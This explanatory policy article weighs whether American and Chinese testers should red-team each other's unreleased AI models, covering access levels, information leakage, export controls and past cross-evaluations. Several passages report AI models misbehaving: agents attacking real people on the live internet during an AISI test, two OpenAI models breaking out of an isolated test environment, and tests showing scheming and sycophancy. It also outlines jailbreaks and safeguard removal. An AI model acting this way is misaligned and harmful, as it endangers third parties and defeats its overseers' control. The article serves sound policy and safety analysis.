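# What a Rival Could Learn from Red-Teaming an Unreleased AI Model

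## What outside testers of an unreleased model see and report

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately probing it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities. The companies that build the strongest models do much of this work themselves, but they also let outsiders do some of it. Some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and others are independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research. These outside testers often work on unreleased models, which the developer has not yet made available to the public or never will.

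When outsiders test a model before its release, the developer can still fix it, restrict it or hold it back. But the testers also see things that the developer's competitors would like to know. American developers have mostly accepted that exposure when the tester is their own government or a close ally's. If American and Chinese organisations tested each other's unreleased models, the testers would come from a rival in a technological race, and how much that rival gained would depend on what the testers could see and keep.

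A finding is anything a test produces that someone can pass on. It can be a sentence, such as "this model completed three of ten simulated attacks", or the full transcript of one of those attacks.

### One test from contract to publication

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI tested the model's skill at cyberattacks, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the tasks, the number of attempts and the scores. AISI did not disclose its contract with Anthropic or when it had the model, so information about the early stages of testing has to come from other tests.

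Contracts determine who may test which models, and when. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. Developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

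Developers allow this testing voluntarily and can stop. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, though similar American organisations did get it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

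Testers' contracts include confidentiality terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and rules of engagement. It also lists practical controls from other industries, such as temporary accounts that are disabled automatically and permissions limited to what the evaluator's role requires.

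Outside testers have little time once the developer opens access. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, though at the long end of the range that Charnock and colleagues describe, an assessment can last more than 20 business days. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that a US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers of models with advanced cyber abilities to give the government up to 30 days before release for a classified evaluation.

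Testers may also get documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had when it assessed part of an Anthropic risk report: a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this access learns things that prompting the model would not reveal.

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". On the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The harder task was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which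 AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections and never finished.

Those numbers depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training that testers use to get a model's best performance. For example, Mythos Preview got ten attempts at the network attack, with up to 100 million tokens for each. If the true success rate is three in ten, a tester who allows a single attempt will miss the complete takeover 70% of the time, while ten attempts will all fail less than 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power is about 0.028). Performance was also still climbing when the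 model reached the token limit, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised it further, so the published score probably understates what the model can do.

Testers also need somewhere to run the model and a scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the set-up for a different cyber test in July 2026, which covered seven models and 122 runs. The institute ran the models as agents inside virtual machines that separated them from its other systems. It deliberately gave them internet access and, as a trusted partner of the developers, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

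Every run leaves a log, which records far more than the score. After a security alert during the July test, AISI's staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. In 10 runs, they found agents acting against real people and organisations on the live internet, which a table of success rates would not have shown. Logs are therefore the most informative thing a tester holds, for safety and for anything else. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename.

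The tester reports to the developer before the public hears much. In its post, AISI did not describe what it told Anthropic about Mythos Preview. METR has been more open about this stage. In a pilot between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions.

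Outside testers publish only a small part of what they see. AISI's ten attempts at one task, at up to 100 million tokens each, add up to as much as a billion tokens of activity. AISI published the number of full solutions, the average number of steps, and a chart of progress against tokens used, but no transcripts. It also noted that its simulated networks lack active defenders. The public learns even less from some other testing. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports, according to Asia Society.

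### What each level of access shows

The lowest level of access is the ordinary API, through which outside software sends prompts to a model and receives answers. A tester with only this access sees the same kind of answers and refusals a paying customer would see, but earlier. That is enough to discover that a safeguard fails, but it is a poor way to measure ability, because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model could have done the task, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few runs for a reliable result.

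Testers can learn considerably more through the same interface when the developer relaxes the safeguards. The developer may supply a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse, or turn off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Testers can then estimate the upper limit of a dangerous ability and, by comparing results with and without the safeguards, how much protection the safeguards give. AISI ran its July test with safeguards relaxed.

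Testers with deeper access can also see reasoning traces and logits. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before it replies, help a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines or underperforms. Developers often hide or summarise these traces for ordinary users, but METR received raw ones from all four companies in its pilot. Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before choosing one. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A tester can therefore calculate that a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries without sampling tens of thousands of replies. Logits also contain some information about the model's internal dimensions.

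Fine-tuning lets the tester train the model further on examples the tester chooses. This shows which abilities safety training has hidden but not removed, and how little effort it takes to restore them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester who can both fine-tune a model and examine its safety classifiers will learn ways to bypass the classifiers, which an adversary could use.

The highest level of access is to the weights, the model's trained parameters. A tester who has them can read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and its gradients, which measure how a change in each parameter would alter the output. They can also copy the model and run it where the developer cannot monitor it. Anyone can get this level of access to an open-weight model by downloading its weights.

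The order is not rigid, because a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and still let testers fine-tune the model or inspect some of its internals through a special API. Charnock and colleagues use three broader classes. Black-box access covers prompts and outputs, sometimes with reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds limited internals such as log-probabilities, and white-box access covers everything. They report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

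### Five ways for information to leave a test

A rival's tester could learn five kinds of information. The first is elicitation methods, such as a set of prompts and a scaffold that get a model further through a simulated attack than a plain request would. The second is transcripts, which the rival could use for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The third is logits and other technical traces, which may give clues to the model's architecture. The fourth is test scores, which are evidence of how capable the model is. The fifth is prompts that get past a classifier, which are useful both for fixing the weakness and for exploiting it.

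Testing by a rival harms the developer only through marginal leakage, which is what the tester learns beyond what public access, publications and open weights already reveal. For example, a rival who measures a model's score on a coding test learns nothing new if the developer has already published that score. Less is publicly known about an unreleased model because the public cannot query it, but usually something is, since the developer may have published its methods or may sell a closely related model.

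### Where official US–China contact stands

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the choice of participants, who were general diplomats and security officials without technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

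The subject came up again when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, twelve days after US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent announced the two countries now had a dialogue and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

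Trump and Xi confirmed both at their Washington summit days later. The two governments' statements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. They are nearly identical, though the American text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

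In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the US and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

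The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews headlined its report on the day *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No report of a separate November round of the dialogue has surfaced. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

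The sources reviewed here contain no record of a joint American–Chinese test of an unreleased model. Neither government announced one in September, and in November Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices, which would not require either side to show the other a model. It is also unclear who would do the testing. CAISI has the expertise but no power over releases, and Asia Society's assessment is that China still lacks an evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority. The nearest precedent is between allies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British institutes.

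## The case against letting a rival's testers in

People who oppose American and Chinese testers examining each other's models mostly accept that testing makes AI safer. They object that the knowledge behind a good test also helps to build a stronger model, and that a rival who takes part will gain some of it. RAND, an American policy research institute, sets out this reasoning in detail in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). It still favours engaging Chinese experts on AI safety, but preferably on subjects other than the technology itself.

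### How help with safety becomes help with capability

RAND concedes that the United States has a stake in the safety of Chinese AI, since a large accident or a failure in an autonomous weapon could do damage far beyond China. But many methods for making AI safer are dual use, meaning they can also make it more capable.

Some techniques are directly dual use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. This works whatever the raters prefer. As RAND points out, it can teach a model to uphold freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology.

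A rival could also repurpose a safety method, and this is the part of the argument most closely related to red-teaming. RAND gives the example of an evaluation that measures how well a model carries out cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train the model to do so. Such an evaluation needs realistic tasks and a reliable way to check whether the model succeeded. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked, needs the same two things. AISI's simulated network attacks would therefore be good for training models as well as testing them.

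Safety research can also yield insights that later make models more capable. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model, and researchers pursue it largely to show that a system is safe. In a few cases, according to RAND, its discoveries have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems. These changes made the systems more efficient but no safer. Efficiency matters most to developers who are short of computing power, such as Chinese companies under American export controls on chips.

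RAND's final worry, which would remain even if no secrets leaked, is that China would be more likely to use its AI in weapons and critical infrastructure if that AI became more reliable and easier to control. That could make China a stronger competitor. It could also put slightly safer but still unreliable systems in places where a failure might start a military crisis or cause an accident that spreads across borders.

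This part of the argument is hard to assess because RAND supports it with a nuclear precedent rather than evidence about AI. The same reasoning also counts against almost any help with safety, and RAND admits that even some non-technical advice could have the same effect.

Protecting these secrets could matter even if China's skilled researchers would discover most of them anyway. RAND partly agrees that they would, but argues that a lead of "even just months" could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. If capabilities advanced twice as fast, a three-month lead would represent twice as much progress. This argument applies particularly well to unreleased models, since many are only weeks or months from release and the advantage of seeing one early wouldn't last much longer than that.

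RAND therefore prefers talks on risk management frameworks, the running of a safety institute, and "red lines", the thresholds at which a model's abilities or behaviour call for more concern. It also suggests discussing "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises particular precautions if a model reaches a particular level of ability. The United States might also learn from these talks, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still debating. RAND's list would cover the new US–China incident channel but not mutual red-teaming of unreleased models.

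### The nuclear launch locks

Both sides of this debate cite the United States' decision in the early 1960s to share basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union, its main enemy. These locks prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Bucknall and colleagues say the sharing was possible because both countries saw the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. RAND adds that American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact, and that the lack of such a history impeded later cooperation with China and Pakistan.

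When China later asked for help with its own locks, in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought the answer would reveal too much about the design of American weapons. By then their locks were more elaborate, with parts deep inside the weapon.

RAND reports a fear that firmer control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. This is the original, nuclear version of the seatbelt argument. American officials also saw legal obstacles, and the Pakistanis worried that the technology might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons.

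Not everyone thought such caution made the world safer. After Pakistan's military coup, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (1999) criticised the US government for failing to extend its Cold War prudence to new nuclear powers, and warned that political chaos in Pakistan could lead to a catastrophic nuclear accident.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited what American scientists could tell their French counterparts, so the two sides compromised. The French described their own work on nuclear weapon locks, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track but gave them no designs.

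For AI testing, the precedent favours the sceptics more than it first appears to. The United States could describe an early lock to the Soviets without showing them a warhead. Red-teamers have to work with the model itself, so they are closer to the Chinese engineers in the 1990s, who could not have learned about the lock without learning about the weapon. The French arrangement is more encouraging, because it shows that safety advice to a rival or an ally can sometimes be useful even with very little detail.

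### Four risks, and why evaluation is a harder area

In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together at an acceptable risk. They identified four dangers. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It could help the rival more than it helps the leader. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, as when a study of AI-driven cyberattacks requires detailed knowledge of a country's power grid or networks. And it could give a hostile participant a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor in a shared system.

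The paper then assesses four areas of work for these dangers and finds two of them less challenging. The first is research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The parties can often limit themselves to claims that everyone already knows about. The precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The second is writing shared protocols and best practices, which mostly puts existing common knowledge into agreed words. Both still carry some risk. For example, an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also notice its security systems.

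Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely. A partner can tamper with shared computing power or software, or use it to build dangerous systems. Evaluations measure a model without improving it, so they are unlikely to advance the global frontier directly, but they may help a rival catch up. Some specify elicitation methods that also improve a model in ordinary use, and a developer who wants a dangerous ability can use a numerical test of it as a target.

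The risk depends on the form of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues see limited opportunity for sabotage in writing a benchmark together, and little sensitive information in testing whether a model produces false or biased content. Joint testing exercises are riskier because partners may need privileged access to the models and the testing systems, and could compromise both. A Chinese team probing an unreleased American model for cyber abilities would combine most of the features that worry Bucknall and colleagues: a sensitive subject, strong elicitation and privileged access.

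Even so, they say their ranking does not mean rivals should avoid the harder areas. They compared risks and left the specific benefits of each area to later work. A government can use the ranking to decide where to take the most care, but not to conclude that a joint test would do more harm than good.

### A Chinese request for Mythos

American officials have already faced something close to a real proposal. In April 2026, at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic refused. The Carnegie Endowment was hosting the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial conversation of the kind that often prepares the way for formal talks. The New York Times broke the story in May, and TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises it. The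 request alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council, and US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

That last claim is one government's interpretation of the other's motives. China could also have had a defensive reason to ask, since Anthropic was giving selected companies access to Mythos so that they could find and patch holes in their software. But the same ability can be used to find holes in other people's software. If China proposed red-teaming the model, it would be asking for much the same access, and Washington would probably respond similarly.

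### The June 2026 export order

Two months later the US government went much further than turning down one request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

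The department had used similar letters before, typically to restrict sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies its two legal grounds. One was the department's power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, which include China and Russia.

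The June order also treated remote use of a model through an API as an export, so a foreign tester would have needed a licence just to send the model a prompt. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had taken the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

Accounts of the motive differ. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials the night before the order to share the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the weakness. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export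 controls on latest AI models* (2026).

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House imposed the limits partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised it in their conversations about the order. In July, Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state for economic affairs, gave a broader reason in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, telling Seth (2026) that the administration wanted to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the US and allied countries.

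Anthropic disputed that the weakness was serious. When its staff repeated the tests, less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities. If that is right, a rival would have gained almost nothing new in this case, and the government shut down access over something a rival already had. Anthropic was not neutral, since it wanted to get its product back on the market. But the case is a warning that officials may react to a model's reputation as much as to what a particular finding adds.

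On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the government over wider access. In exchange for the eased controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose restrictions.

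### What a Chinese tester would face today

The June order is no longer in force, so a Chinese tester does not need a licence under it. The Commerce Department issued another AI export rule in November 2026, but *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on chips, not on access to models.

Anthropic's policy is a more immediate barrier. The company already barred use of its services from China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations more than 50% owned by companies based there, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies under Chinese control may face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could distil Anthropic's models to advance their own. Such demands are perhaps the strongest reason to distrust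 a confidentiality agreement with a Chinese tester, because the people who sign it may be sincere and still be unable to refuse their government.

Anthropic wrote these rules for customers and could presumably make an exception for a tester. But it would be unwise to do so without asking Washington, given the company's promises to the government and the speed of the June order. Other developers are in a similar position. Sobhan also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without any public order. In practice, a Chinese team would need consent from both the developer and the US government, and no standing procedure exists for getting it.

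### Why Beijing might refuse American testers

China's government and developers have their own reasons for caution. No Chinese official appears to have argued publicly against American red-teamers, so the case has to rest on the government's and developers' interests and on what Chinese figures have said about related subjects.

The most likely American tester, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also decides what chips Chinese companies may buy. A Chinese developer that let CAISI examine an unreleased model would show its progress to the department best placed to slow it down. US officials might tighten the chip controls if the model did well, or conclude that the controls were working if it did poorly.

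China could also fear sabotage. Pakistan worried that American launch locks might contain a hidden switch, and the backdoors that Bucknall and colleagues describe could raise a similar worry about AI models. A tester with deep access to a Chinese model might also keep its weaknesses secret for later use. The June order probably added to the distrust. Some European lawmakers, whose countries are American allies, called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". That power applies to American models, not Chinese ones, but it gives other governments a reason to doubt that cooperation on AI would survive a dispute.

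Relations with the American developers are also poor. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry hit back after Amodei called on the United States to curb China's AI capabilities (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates a widely read post from the same month about who should control advanced AI, written by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best systems cheaply available to everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control them. The post was not about testing, but a developer whose staff think this way is unlikely to welcome American testers.

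Chinese developers that publish their weights would still have less to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI. Refusing American testers protects their models only until release, except for any they never intend to publish.

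## The case for joint testing despite some leakage

People who want American and Chinese organisations to test each other's models can accept that a rival would learn something, but they need to show that it would learn little and that the models would become much safer in return. Hardly anyone has argued publicly that each side should test the other's unreleased models. Most writers who come close propose something more modest, so the strongest case draws on arguments by people who might not support the full proposal.

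### A dangerous model harms both countries

Someone who wants to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid can use an American or a Chinese model, as Knight and Singer (2026) point out in their Foreign Affairs article, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. If an American model refuses to help and an equally capable Chinese one agrees, the American safeguards have done very little to protect anyone, including Americans.

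Harm can also spread through trade. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two academics, S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who compare the global effects of a cyberattack that shuts down much of China's manufacturing to those of the COVID pandemic.

Chinese authors make similar arguments. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries that if one country's AI system malfunctions and disrupts the other's networks, the second government may have little time to decide whether the disruption was deliberate, and could retaliate by mistake. Testers who had already seen how a model fails would be better able to recognise an accident.

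Two former officials and the head of an AI company see a need for the US and China to cooperate on AI, though none of them was asking for joint tests of unreleased models. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, argues that neither country can afford to race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, on a "growing need" for cooperation. It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants to keep restricting China's access to chips but thinks that pacing AI development globally will require China's cooperation.

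RAND objects that help with safety is often help with capability too. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, replies that it matters how much a technique helps with each. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Sheehan thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. These numbers are only illustrative, as there is no standard unit of safety. But the reply shifts the argument from safety research in general to particular findings. For example, a report that a filter misses a certain kind of request helps the developer repair the filter and does almost nothing to make the model more capable.

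Shared harm is a reason for joint testing only if a rival's testers would catch problems that the developer's own testers miss. American testers probably would catch some of these problems in Chinese models. Knight and Singer explain that Beijing has historically cared most about "content security", which means keeping models from producing politically undesirable material, and that Chinese companies and regulators concentrated on this. Beijing has more recently started to pay attention to biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

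There is less evidence that Chinese testers would catch what Americans miss. Sheehan expects that some future advances in testing may come from China, but this is a prediction, while Xiao offers an actual case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain the incident. That help did not require anyone to show a rival an unreleased model, because Z.ai's model was already available to anyone.

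### What rivals learn from each other's released models

American and Chinese organisations already test each other's released models. The only added disadvantage of a joint test for a developer would therefore be whatever it revealed beyond those tests, which may not be much.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows how much a Chinese evaluator can find out. The state-backed laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Nine were American: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eight were Chinese and one was French. The study included Claude despite Anthropic's ban on use from China.

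The laboratory looked at seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. It set two thresholds. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the "red line", its developer should stop developing and deploying it until they have reduced the risk.

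No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were in the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. It gave no zone for collusion, which depends on how several agents interact. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. The cyber result is now badly out of date, because nine months later Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated takeover of a corporate network.

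The laboratory also measured general ability, which American developers might worry about revealing. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1-0528 both scored 86.7%. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that require tools, o4-mini scored 61.2% and R1-0528 scored 50.3%. A Chinese developer could see from these scores where it had caught up with OpenAI's small reasoning model and where it had not. Some of the testing software came from an American ally, since the laboratory used Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI built.

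Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results on extreme risks were similar to Anthropic's, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. This is good evidence that Chinese testers are competent and take the same dangers seriously. It also slightly weakens the argument from shared harm, because a second team adds less if it finds the same things.

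In the US, CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models. Knight and Singer cite the US government's figures for R1-0528, which followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, produced harmful responses 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American systems. R1-0528 is open-weight, so American testers could download it and attack it as often as they liked without DeepSeek's permission.

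Chinese models from other developers have similar weaknesses. In May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander cited a risk evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which found that the model refused requests for help making bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

Evaluators on both sides have thus measured abilities, refusals and resistance to attack without any cooperation agreement. Testing an unreleased model would give them this information earlier, but only by a short time if the developer released the model on schedule. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI through SpaceX, has proposed that leading companies review each other's models for a week or two before release, and the American executive order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days. Either head start would usually be shorter than the lead of months that RAND wants to protect.

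This reasoning applies poorly in two cases. If a developer never intends to release a model, testing gives the rival access it would not otherwise have had. And if testers get more than customers ever will, such as full reasoning traces or a version without safeguards, they keep an advantage even after release.

The case is therefore strongest for Chinese open-weight models. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. A test before publication is the last chance to fix a problem in every copy, and the developer would give up only a few weeks of secrecy. These models are also no longer a minor concern, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance with open weights in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

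An unreleased American model with closed weights is a harder case, because even after release a Chinese tester could only send it prompts. A reciprocal deal would therefore require American developers to expose more than Chinese ones. But it would also give American testers an early look at models that anyone in the United States could soon run.

### Two competitors test each other's models

Supporters can also cite a precedent from summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for largely the same customers, ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's half.

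OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public, and OpenAI ran its tests through the public API. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests. Apart from that, OpenAI's testers had roughly the same access as a paying customer.

OpenAI's tests covered four subjects. In the first, models had to obey the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, did well, and both matched o3's perfect score on a test in which users tried to trick them into revealing a password. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In the scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4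 schemed least often, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than with it off.

Anthropic tested for misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and abilities that could help a model undermine safety tests and human oversight. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that every model tested except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised the most concern about misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o4-mini also cooperated too readily, and that the models' responses included detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models appeared to be seriously misaligned.

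OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. It was more enthusiastic about scenarios it had not concentrated on, including whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior". It also found errors in its automatic grader while checking the jailbreak results. These benefits are real but fairly modest. OpenAI also warned against sweeping comparisons because each company knew its own models better.

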